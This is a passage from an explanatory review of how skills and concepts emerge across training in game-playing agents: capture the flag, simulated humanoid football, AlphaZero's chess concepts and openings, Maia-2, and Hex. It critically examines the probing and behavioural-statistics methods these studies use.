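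The rate also can't show that the same skill came back. The clustering program groups clips that are similar in the 56 facts, which include the agent's location and what it can see. An early agent might spend time near its own flag because it hasn't learned to find its way around, and a late one because it is guarding the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report a test that would distinguish these possibilities. One such test would be to move an attacker towards the base and see whether early and late agents respond the same way.

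They connect the return of defence to the reward weights. Defence became more common as the penalty for opposing captures grew, and a larger penalty gives an agent more reason to prevent captures. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is only that the two rose together. Agents inherited reward weights along with whole networks, so a weight could have spread because it came from an agent that was strong for other reasons. Training a second population with the penalty held fixed would have tested the explanation directly.

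Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Capture the Flag*, an article on DeepMind's website, that agents followed teammates less often as they learned to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". This is plausible because two players who stay together cannot attack and defend at once. In a version of the game without opponents, pairs of trained agents captured 37 flags per match, while pairs whose networks lacked a slower-updating component captured 23. This gives some indirect support, since the trained agents coordinated well, but the test did not measure how much of that was due to following less.

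The rates also allow a comparison with people. Jaderberg and colleagues treated the 32 rates as a profile and measured the Hellinger distance between the profile p of an agent and the profile q of human players:

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The distance between two profiles ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no behaviour in common. The agents' profile was closest to that of people after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. According to the 2019 article, the agents had surpassed strong human players at around 180,000 games. They kept improving after 200,000 games, but their mix of behaviours became less human.

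### Football with simulated bodies

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) used a football game between teams of two simulated humanoids. Each agent controls 56 joint movements, and even standing up is difficult. There are no fouls, and the ball bounces off the edges of the pitch. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* announced the paper's later publication in *Science Robotics*.

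The training had three stages. A network first learned to imitate about 1 hour and 45 minutes of recorded human movement. Other agents then practised four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. Finally, populations of 16 agents played full matches, with the earlier training steering them towards useful movements. The behaviour curves cover this last stage, which lasted 80 billion steps, or about six weeks.

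During this last part, agents were rewarded for scoring goals, for how fast the player nearest the ball moved towards it, and for how fast the ball moved towards the opponents' goal. They received no reward for passing or for keeping out of a teammate's way. The rewards and drills directly encouraged individual skills, which partly explains why Liu and colleagues found that movement and ball control developed before teamwork.

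Liu and colleagues took 16 snapshots of the population over training. The three strongest agents in each snapshot played 100 games each against a fixed set of 13 evaluation agents of varied skill and style. The table shows some of the statistics they tracked, along with the result of a passing test.

| Statistic | What it measures | First day | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Share of falls from which a player recovers | Rises to 80% within six hours | Already close to its best |
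| Possession | Share of time the team had the last touch | Rises quickly | Improves for at least a week |
| Division of labour | How rarely both teammates crowd the ball | Falls | Rises above 0.85 |
| Teammates spread out | Share of time they are at least 5 m apart | Falls | Rises slightly after a week |
| Pass frequency | Share of touches that are passes of 5 m or more | Low | Reaches 6% |
| Pass range | Share of passes of 10 m or more | Stays below 20% | Reaches about 40% |
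| Passing test | Tendency to kick towards the teammate's side | Falls below 50% | Reaches 60% |

Liu and colleagues identify two stages from these curves. The first lasts about 24 hours, or 1.5 billion steps. During it, players learn to move and win the ball, and both teammates often chase it. In the second, one player goes for the ball while the other often runs up the pitch to receive a pass. The first stage is less than 2% of the training steps, so evenly spaced checkpoints could easily miss the fall in teamwork.

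Late in training, the off-ball player also took up better positions. Liu and colleagues measured this with a statistic from the analysis of human football. It multiplies the chance that a pass reaches a given spot, the chance that the receiver controls it there and the chance of scoring from that spot. The increase in this statistic suggests that keeping away from the ball was useful for scoring.

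Division of labour is the clearest case of a statistic that fell and then recovered. The paper's appendix defines it as

D = 1 − C/B

where B is the share of time that at least one teammate is within two metres of the ball, and C is the share of time that both are. If one player is near the ball 50% of the time and both are there 40% of the time, D = 1 − 40/50 = 0.2. If these figures change to 60% and 9%, D rises to 0.85. The main text describes the statistic as the share of time when exactly one player is near the ball, which would give 0.10 and 0.51 in the same example. A reader needs the formula to know what 0.85 means.

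The division-of-labour score was higher at the start of training than a few hours later, and then rose again. The high early score is weak evidence of teamwork, because players who can barely stand up seldom reach the ball together. The later rise is better evidence because other curves support it. At least one player was still near the ball much of the time, while the share of time that both were there fell sharply. But the average distance between teammates grew only slightly, so "division of labour" here mainly means that the second player stopped competing for the ball.

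### Checking the football curves with other tests

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents responded to one another by moving one object in the starting scene to a random position and measuring how much an agent's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times the effect of moving the teammate and 700 times the effect of moving an opponent. By the end of training, it had less than 5 times the effect of moving the teammate and less than 10 times the effect of moving an opponent. The ratios fell at least partly because the effects of moving the teammate or an opponent grew.

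The passing test measures behaviour and uses no linear probe. A player starts deep in its own half with the ball, and its teammate waits on the left or right wing. The player gets a score of 1 if its first forward kick goes towards the teammate's side, 0 if it goes to the other side, and 0.5 if the player kicks backwards or a defender reaches the ball first.

The average fell below 50% early in training, so players kicked away from their teammate more often than towards it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the players may have been trying to avoid obstructing each other. The test detected this habit, though people watching matches would probably not have labelled it as a stage.

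The final score of 60% is a modest improvement. It could mean 60 kicks in 100 towards the teammate and 40 away, or 50 towards, 30 away and 20 cases worth half a point. Liu and colleagues also measured how the agents valued a pass, by checking whether an agent's estimate of future goals was higher when the ball was travelling towards the teammate. The correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours and ended between 0.2 and 0.4. Together, the two results are evidence that the agents had a limited preference for passing.

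The football study also shows how much statistics can leave out. When the researchers trained populations without the drills, players in two of the three runs crossed the pitch by rolling on the floor. Their speed was low, but no speed statistic could show that they were rolling. In the third run, players could run but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands.

Liu and colleagues trained three populations by the standard method, and all three reached similar strength, but the behaviour statistics come from the top agents in just one. The researchers point out that their error bars describe variation between 300 games, not between training runs. A narrow error bar therefore doesn't show that another run would have the same dip in teamwork at the same time.

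### Choosing what to count and where to divide it

With several rates, a researcher can describe a checkpoint that passes more often and wins the ball more reliably but still crowds it. A single stage name would leave out some of these facts. Tracking several rates also produces many curves, and someone has to choose which to show. The main figure for capture the flag shows three of 32 behaviours and three of 13 reward weights. The chosen behaviours change strikingly during training, and a reader who sees only those might think that most behaviours rise and fall dramatically. Jaderberg and colleagues reduce this risk by also publishing all 32 rates for several points in training.

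The boundaries between stages are a matter of judgement in both studies. The football boundary at 1.5 billion steps has a clear basis, because division of labour stops falling and starts to rise there, but other curves fit it less well. Players already made occasional short passes in the first stage, and their balance kept improving for at least a week into the second. Jaderberg and colleagues give no numerical rule for their three stages. Someone interested mainly in teammate following would probably put the boundaries around its rise and fall, but these might not suit someone studying reward weights.

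*Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) describes an attacker that progresses from naive shooting to rebounds and shots adapted to the defender. In games of two attackers against one defender, however, the attacker learned to choose between passing and running with the ball according to what the defender did. One policy contains both options, and how often each appears depends on the defender it faces.

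*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) counts four team behaviours after 500 training episodes, averaged over 100 runs. Attackers moved in tandem in over 98% of episodes and flanked the defenders in over 94%, so at least 92% of episodes contained both. Giving each episode only one label would have hidden this overlap. The trained agents' episodes lasted 83 steps on average, more than four times as long as the random agents' episodes, so any behaviour had more time to occur at least once. A rate per step would have made the comparison fairer. The rates were reported for only one point in training, so they don't show whether a behaviour had been more common earlier.

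*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) reports behaviour counts for football policies that already had strategy names. Over five matches in which each policy played against itself, "defensive passer" completed an average of 116 passes, against 70 for "flank pass". "Flank pass" won the ball back more often, 36 times a match against 26. Their shot counts, 7 and 9, varied too much between matches for five games to show a difference. The passing figures fit the name "defensive passer", but they come from self-play, and a team can complete more passes when its opponents do little to stop it.

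## Chess concepts and opening play across AlphaZero's training

While the capture-the-flag and football studies counted what agents did, McGrath and colleagues measured which human chess concepts a probe could read from AlphaZero's network at each checkpoint, then compared the results with its play. They released a first version in 2021, and *PNAS* published a revised one in 2022. One co-author, Vladimir Kramnik, was world chess champion from 2000 to 2007.

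Chess suits this approach because players have spent centuries naming its ideas and programmers have turned many of them into formulas. AlphaZero is also a demanding test case because it trained only on its own games, so if its network contains anything like king safety, the concept did not come from imitating people.

### From a chess idea to a score

In this study, a concept is any function that turns a position into a number. The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up hand-written terms. Its king-safety term, for example, depends on how many enemy pieces attack the squares around the king and how well pawns shelter it. The researchers wrote another 116, many of which indicate whether something is true of the position, such as whether a side can capture the opponent's queen.

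To score one concept, they followed these steps:

1. They picked 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase database and removed duplicate positions. They used up to 100,000 of the remaining positions to fit the probe, and kept two further sets of 30,000 for tuning and testing. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions were "yes" and half "no".
2. They calculated the value of the concept, c, in every position.
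3. They ran the positions through one checkpoint and recorded the 16,384 activations, z, at the end of one layer.
4. They fitted a linear probe that predicts c from z, and scored it on the test positions.
5. They repeated this for all 20 layers and for many checkpoints.

With 209 concepts and 20 layers, one checkpoint needs 4,180 probes. Each probe minimises

(1/N) Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

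The first term is the average squared error over N positions. In the second term, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe is sparse, meaning that it uses only a small share of the activations.

Probes for concepts with a range of values get an r² score. Probes for yes-or-no concepts get a score of 2a − 1, where a is the share of correct answers. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8, and one at chance level (50%) scores 0.

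Probes on the raw board serve as layer zero, and probes on the untrained network serve as step zero. Probes for random targets score zero everywhere.

The sparsity penalty affects what a rising score means. In the simplest measure of material, the difference between the two sides is a weighted sum of the pieces on the raw board, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A linear probe without a penalty could compute this sum perfectly at layer zero, but the sparse probes could not, and their score rose only with training and with depth in the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits a probe to part of the board, and that later layers represent the difference compactly. A score can therefore rise because the network has gathered information into fewer activations, even if a linear probe without a penalty could have extracted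 it from the start.

An early checkpoint moves almost at random and rarely reaches the kinds of positions found in human games, so a low score may come partly from unfamiliar positions.

### What the network represents, when and where

For each concept, the researchers plotted the probe scores by training step and layer, in what they call what-when-where plots. The clearest result is for Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of which side is better. Probes after ten layers predicted this score with an r² above 0.75 from 64,000 training steps onwards. The r² was very low early in training, rose substantially only after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000.

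| Concept | What it measures | Pattern in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 steps |
| Queen capture | Whether a side can take the opponent's queen | High accuracy, rising over the early layers |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could checkmate at once if it were their turn | High accuracy, rising through the whole network |
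| Threats | Stockfish's combined value of many kinds of threat | Fairly low; in trained networks, peaks in an early layer and then drops |
| Material score | Piece values adjusted for the position | After 100,000 steps, harder to read from later layers |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | How many of a side's pawns stand on squares of the same colour as its only bishop | Low even at its peak |

Many concepts follow the same pattern as the total score. Probes can barely predict them from the raw board or the untrained network. Probe accuracy starts to climb at around 32,000 training steps, and in trained networks it rises with depth until about the tenth layer and then stays flat.

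The rise with depth occurs partly because each step of the network's computation combines information only from neighbouring squares. It therefore takes several layers to work out that a bishop can capture a queen across the board, and captures from nearby become readable in earlier layers.

The result for mate threats is more surprising, because the concept depends on a move the opponent has not yet made. It suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without the tree search.

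A drop in probe accuracy in later layers may mean that the network used the information and then discarded it, or that it stored the information in a form a linear probe cannot read. In either case, probing only the last layer would have missed the information.

Low scores are harder to interpret. Pawn concepts account for a disproportionate number of them. The researchers suspect that the sparsity penalty is responsible, because there are more pawns than any other kind of piece and a probe needs to draw on many squares to track them. The combined threats concept also scores low, perhaps for a different reason. Probes detect specific threats well, so the network may represent threats but value them differently from Stockfish.

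Concepts don't simply appear in order of their difficulty for people. A beginner can see at a glance whether a player has both bishops (the bishop pair), but *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the plots show this concept most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no single r² value marks when a concept becomes present, so its onset depends on the threshold chosen. They also repeated the plots for a second training run with a different seed and report "remarkable consistency" between the runs. Two runs are a small sample, but their similarity makes it less likely that the common rise at 32,000 steps was a chance result of one run.

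### Material first, then king safety and mobility

The probes do not show how a concept relates to what the network does with a position. To get closer to this, the researchers reversed the direction of the prediction. They used the concept values to predict v, AlphaZero's own estimate of the result:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for one position, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to +1. Each checkpoint has its own fitted weights. A large weight means the estimate tends to rise with that concept when the others stay the same.

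The first version of this analysis used only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had moved close to the piece values that people use, which AlphaZero had not been given.

In the second version, the list contained six of Stockfish's broader concepts: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack, and space depends on how many safe squares a side has near the centre. Imbalance compares combinations of pieces. For example, a pair of bishops scores higher than a bishop and a knight. The researchers put all six concepts on a common scale so that they could compare the weights.

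Material became important first. The weights of king safety, mobility and threats grew substantially only from 32,000 training steps, around when probes could read these concepts well. McGrath and colleagues also found that the weight of material later fell as that of king safety rose. They compare this to how people learn, first counting pieces and later considering more factors.

The order in which AlphaZero acquires chess concepts is better established than the training step at which each appears. In the 2021 version, material comes into use at 16,000 steps, the other main concepts at 32,000, and space late in training. The 2022 version averages over three seeds and counts a concept as present when its weight first differs significantly from zero. Material and space then both appear at 2,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after 8,000. Material therefore appears after one-eighth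 as many steps as in the 2021 version, and space moves from one of the last concepts to one of the first.

The weights also need careful reading because the concepts overlap. A side with more pieces usually attacks more squares, so the weight on mobility depends on whether the list also includes material. The weights are also only correlational, since they describe how the estimate varies across positions from human games.

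### A rapid change in opening moves

The researchers tracked AlphaZero's play using the move probabilities from its policy, without search. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy gave all 20 possible first moves almost equal probability. It then quickly came to favour 1. e4 and 1. d4, which move the king's or queen's pawn forward two squares. The shift to 1. e4 took about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run.

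AlphaZero's replies to 1. e4 changed in the same period. Four of Black's 20 possible replies are standard in human chess. AlphaZero gave these four a combined probability of 20% at the start of training, as expected by chance, and 80% by 60,000 steps.

After the moves 1. e4 e5, AlphaZero began to favour both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, which brings out a knight, but it dropped 2. d4 almost as quickly as it had taken it up. Checkpoints from before and after this period would show only the rise of 2. Nf3.

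McGrath and colleagues propose that the network learns the value of the pieces between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, discovers standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000, and refines them for the rest of training. They suggest that it needs concepts such as material and mobility before it can recognise a good opening. The timing fits, but the periods overlap, and so much improves at once that the timing cannot show which change caused which. The evidence would be stronger if delaying one concept also delayed the openings.

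*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* rules out one simple explanation for the timing. Training starts with a million positions from random games, and the openings might have improved as soon as this poor material ran out. But each step uses 4,096 positions, so the network gets through a million in about 244 steps, long before step 25,000.

The timing still depends on the training setup. A new copy of the network took over the self-play games every 1,000 steps, and the researchers expect the change to come earlier or later if the network is replaced more or less often. They also cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a tenth of its previous value at 100,000 steps. This may partly explain why many scores had levelled off by 128,000 steps.

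### AlphaZero's openings and human history

ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know* describes retraining AlphaZero as a chance to "replay history" and see whether it turns out differently. The researchers compared the network's first moves with those in recorded human games since the fifteenth century. They measured variety by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each first move. Twenty equally likely moves give an entropy of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, and always opening with the same move gives 0. The last column of the table gives the number of equally likely moves that would produce each entropy.

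| First moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after 1 million steps, average of three runs | 2.86 | About 7 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | About 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, late twentieth century | 1.87 | About 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with every option and narrowed them down. People started with an overwhelming preference for 1. e4 and slowly broadened their choice.

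The contrast is real, but differences between the two records could explain it. AlphaZero's record begins with random moves, while the human record begins with players who already knew the game well. The human figures combine many players with different tastes, and the figure for 1400–1800 comes from only 135 games. AlphaZero's self-play included deliberate randomness to keep the games varied, and the policy learned partly from those games, so some of its final variety comes from the training method.

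Separate runs of AlphaZero did not settle on the same openings either. The Ruy Lopez begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black's two main replies are 3…Nf6 (the Berlin defence) and 3…a6. The table gives the probability of three replies at the end of four training runs.

| Training run | 3…Nf6 (Berlin defence) | 3…a6 | 3…Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
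| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin defence in two training runs and 3…a6 in two others. Many experts now consider these replies equally good, which may explain why the runs differed. A researcher with only one run would probably have reported that AlphaZero had found the better reply.

The Berlin defence to the Ruy Lopez was long considered slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. One run of AlphaZero adopted it after about 100,000 steps, a tenth of the way through training. The concept plots were consistent across runs, but the runs split over the Ruy Lopez, which suggests that broad concepts are more repeatable than particular moves.

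### Kramnik's reading of the games

The researchers also had checkpoints play one another and gave Kramnik 100 games from each pairing. Before seeing the other results, he wrote down the differences he noticed.

| Checkpoints | Result for the later one | Main difference Kramnik saw |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 v 32,000 steps | 100 wins | The earlier one misjudges material in complex positions |
| 32,000 v 64,000 steps | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later one understands king safety better in unbalanced positions |
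| 64,000 v 128,000 steps | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses | The later one judges better which attacks will succeed |

The published results for the last pairing add up to 80 games instead of 100, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

Kramnik's order agrees with the value regression, in which material came first and king safety gained weight from 32,000 steps. The regression used the network's estimates of positions from human games, while Kramnik read games AlphaZero had played. Because the methods differ so much, their agreement is some of the best evidence in the study that these labels describe real changes in the agent.

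The "king safety" label is still one person's reading, and a player can lose for many reasons. Kramnik himself thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger in every respect, so "king safety" is his name for only the most visible difference between the two checkpoints.

He also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics, which win material or give checkmate within a few moves, before positional play, which builds advantages slowly. To test this, he chose ten openings that lead to tactical games and ten that lead to quiet ones, all roughly equal for both sides. The checkpoints played 100 games from each opening, with about one second per move.

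| Checkpoints | Type of opening | Later one won | Drawn | Later one lost | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 v 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 v 64,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 v 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 v 128,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

In both intervals, the later checkpoint had a slightly larger advantage in the tactical openings than in the positional ones. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence that AlphaZero learns tactics earlier or faster. The case for "earlier" is weak, because if tactics came first, the positional openings should catch up in the second interval, but the gap grew from 22 Elo points to 29. The positional openings also produced many more draws, which alone could make the stronger side's advantage look smaller.

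The researchers use AlphaZero's search to explain Kramnik's impression. Early in training, the policy gives similar probabilities to many moves, so the search spreads its limited simulations widely and cannot look far ahead. Positional plans require looking further ahead, so they become possible only once the policy has learned to give bad moves low probability. If this explanation is right, part of what Kramnik saw was the search getting deeper, which probes of the network alone would not detect.

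### Errors that the probes share

No probe for the total score was perfect. To see where one went wrong, the researchers took the probe for layer 10 at the end of training and picked out the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 of 30,000.

In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. The positions also had similar activations, so the probe's mistakes are unlikely to be random. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the researchers tried, so they had not searched for a striking case.

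They trace the error to a difference between the two programs. Midway through a queen exchange, one side has taken a queen and the other has not yet taken back. Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over, so its evaluation formula never has to allow for the next capture. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway, so its network has to account for what comes next. The probe apparently picked up this adjustment and counted the capture of the queen in White's favour.

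The explanation is plausible, though the researchers did not test it by changing the search. If it is right, the label "Stockfish's total score" fits AlphaZero's representation closely in most positions but poorly in one recognisable kind of position. An r² of 0.75 does not show this difference because it averages over all the positions.

### Patterns found without labels

To look beyond the concepts they had defined, the researchers also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds recurring patterns without labels.

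At each layer, every square of the board has 256 activations. The method approximates them as a mixture of 36 patterns, called factors, none of which can be present in a negative amount. The researchers fitted the factors on 10,000 positions and then coloured the squares of sample boards according to how strongly each factor was present. Over 20 layers, this gave them 720 factors to interpret.

Some factors were easy to recognise. One showed the squares the player's pieces could reach diagonally, and another did the same for the opponent. In the first layer, these two covered only moves of up to three squares in one direction. A factor in the third layer seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square, which would be useful for working out exchanges. Another appeared to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

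These factors support the probe results on threats, because they show the same gradual computation of possible moves without relying on a definition of a threat. But the researchers named the factors by looking at examples, as Baker and colleagues did with strategies in hide-and-seek. The researchers say that such an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test.

Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. The concept scores also stop rising at about the tenth layer, so most of the 209 concepts seem to describe the first half of the network. The second half may be choosing the move, or computing things that aren't on the list. A later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts outside human chess knowledge.

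### Replications on open chess networks

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so outsiders cannot check these results directly. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project, has trained similar networks by self-play and published them along with checkpoints. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) repeated the probing on a Leela network with almost the same design as AlphaZero's. The study used 12 checkpoints, eight yes-or-no concepts and, as a control, a set of random labels.

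The results had a "striking similarity" to the original plots. The network first learned to represent clearly whether the player was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. Concepts involving pawns were clearer in earlier layers.

This shows that the method and the general pattern carry over to a network that another group trained. It does not confirm the timing, because Leela's checkpoints do not correspond to particular steps of AlphaZero's training. Hammersborg and Strümke left out king safety, mobility and the total score, and did not repeat the value regression or the analysis of openings.

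Other groups have probed fully trained chess transformers, a different type of network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied one that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used sparse linear probes on 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme, then tested the same probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns. The table gives the probes' accuracy.

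| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing pawns on the king's side | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing pawns on the queen's side | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by the fifteenth of 18. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar fall for threats and material, so the pattern isn't unique to AlphaZero. Lomasov and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the deeper layers work in an "alien" way. A more modest possibility is that, by that depth, the network has finished using the concept or has stored it in a form that the probe cannot detect.

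They also conclude from the drop on Chess960 that the network relies on memorised patterns. The table shows a drop of 4 to 11 percentage points. The probes may cause part of it, because they were trained on standard positions and may have picked up features that accompany the concept only in those positions. The network also plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, which supports their reading, but 40 positions per concept are too few to separate the two explanations.

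*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) compares Stockfish's concepts with playing strength at successive layers of a chess network. Preferences for most concepts stayed fairly constant between layers 6 and 10, and playing strength levelled off over the same layers. This links concepts to play, but across the layers of one network rather than over the course of training.

### Whether a readable concept guides the moves

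The probes used by McGrath and colleagues measure only correlation. The researchers do not claim that a successful probe for king safety shows that AlphaZero has a concept of king safety and uses it. The probe might be detecting something that tends to accompany king safety, such as an unmoved row of pawns in front of the king.

The evidence that AlphaZero uses a concept varies from one concept to another. It is strongest for material. Probes could detect material in the network, it predicted AlphaZero's estimate of a position, and Kramnik saw it in the games. King safety has the same three kinds of support. The evidence is weaker for imbalance. Probes could detect it in the early layers but not in the last one, and its weight in predicting the estimate was close to zero for most of training. The network may use imbalance for some intermediate calculation, but it seems to play no direct part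 in the evaluation.

To show that AlphaZero uses a concept, a researcher would have to change that concept alone and observe the effect, which is difficult in chess. Suppose a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook that could capture the queen. Moving the queen out of the rook's line prevents the capture but puts the king in check, so two concepts have changed. The researcher could edit the network's activations instead, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this might put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, where its output would mean little.

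A recent experiment shows how poorly a network's moves can match the concepts that can be read from inside it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players. It takes the player's rating as an input, so the same network can imitate a beginner or an expert. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones.

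Probes for 172 concepts, fitted at 11 rating levels, had an average accuracy of about 96%. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between levels, so the probe scores could not be used to tell beginner play from expert play. Yet in these positions, Maia-2 chose the best move 14% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89% of the time at ratings from 1800 to 1999.

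Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14% to 83% on positions held out from the retraining. The new layer is a kind of probe for the best move, so this mainly shows that the necessary information was already in the activations. In another test, strengthening internal features associated with the relevant concepts raised the share to 43%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16%. This comparison is better evidence that the features affect the moves.

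The Maia-2 experiment shows that two versions of a chess player can have nearly identical concept scores and play very differently, so equal scores for king safety at two AlphaZero checkpoints would not mean that both protect the king equally well. It doesn't show that AlphaZero represented concepts before it used them, because Maia-2 learned from human games and has the same parameters at every rating, whereas AlphaZero's parameters change between checkpoints. Behavioural tests check more directly whether a player uses a concept, and researchers have built them for the board game Hex.

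## Hex concepts tested inside the network and in play

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested the same checkpoints in two ways. They used probes to check whether a concept could be read from the network, and they built positions that the agent could win only by acting on the concept. Their agent was an AlphaZero-type program for Hex, one of about 200 that Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had trained to study how playing strength grows with computing power.

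### The game and nine of its concepts

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides, and the first to join them with an unbroken chain wins. Pieces never move or leave the board, and no game ends in a draw. This study uses a 9 × 9 board, which has 81 cells.

The simplest concept is the bridge. Suppose two black pieces don't touch, but two empty cells each touch both of them. If White plays in one of those cells, Black can connect the pieces by playing in the other. Black can therefore treat the pieces as already connected and use the current move elsewhere.

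Lovering and colleagues took nine concepts from guides to Hex strategy.

| Group | Concept | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge | Either of two empty cells will join two pieces |
| Internal | Crescent, trapezoid and span | Larger patterns, with bridges inside them, that offer several ways to connect |
| Edge | Edge template | A single piece is certain to reach a side of the board |
| Ladder | Bottleneck | The defender can hold off an attacker by blocking every move |
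| Ladder | Escape | A piece already in the attacker's path lets the attacker break through |
| Negative | Dead cell | An empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it |
| Negative | Captured cell | An empty cell that one player can make dead by replying to a move there |

The first seven concepts, which Lovering and colleagues call positive, help a player connect or block. The two negative concepts identify cells where a move would be wasted.

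They also distinguish short-term from long-term versions of a concept. If the two ends of a bridge already connect to Black's sides of the board, completing the bridge wins the game, and the concept is short-term. A bridge in the middle of an unfinished game is long-term.

The main agent has eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search looks at 64 positions before each move. It won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. Black can always win with perfect play, so the agent made at least one mistake in each game it lost.

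### Probes and shuffled boards

Lovering and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell boards with a concept from boards without it, using the activations in one layer. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards, about 2,000 for fitting the probe and 500 for testing it. To make a board with a bridge, they placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added enemy pieces at random. Boards without the concept had the same numbers of pieces, but with the pieces of the pattern scattered.

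A probe could do this fairly well by learning which arrangements of pieces tend to go with a "yes", even if the network had worked out nothing about Hex. To measure this, the researchers picked one random rearrangement of the 81 cells and applied it to every board. The shuffled boards contain the same information as the real ones, but the pieces that formed a bridge now lie in cells that have no special relation to each other. They trained a second probe on the network's activations for these boards and calculated

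selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on shuffled boards

A hypothetical probe that is right on 90% of real boards and 65% of shuffled ones would have a selectivity of 25 percentage points.

The measure comes from language research. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label instead of shuffling the input. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a small neural network with 97.3%. On the random labels, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The two probes were therefore almost equally accurate on the real task, but their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points.

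Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of a language model than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Lovering and colleagues chose the best layer for each Hex concept by accuracy and then reported the selectivity there, so using selectivity instead might have led them to choose other layers.

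Probes for the short-term concepts generally had high selectivity, and those for the long-term concepts had slightly lower selectivity. Selectivity was low for the ladder concepts because probes detected them easily but also did well on the shuffled boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders are easier to memorise because they occur along the edges and so have fewer possible arrangements. The probes' success on ladders is therefore weak evidence about what the network represents, but the low selectivity does not show that the network lacks the concept.

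*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more general objection. It describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored over 74% on random labels, although other tests suggested it was selective. Researchers usually attribute success on random labels entirely to the probe, but the model's activations may make some of those labels easy to recover.

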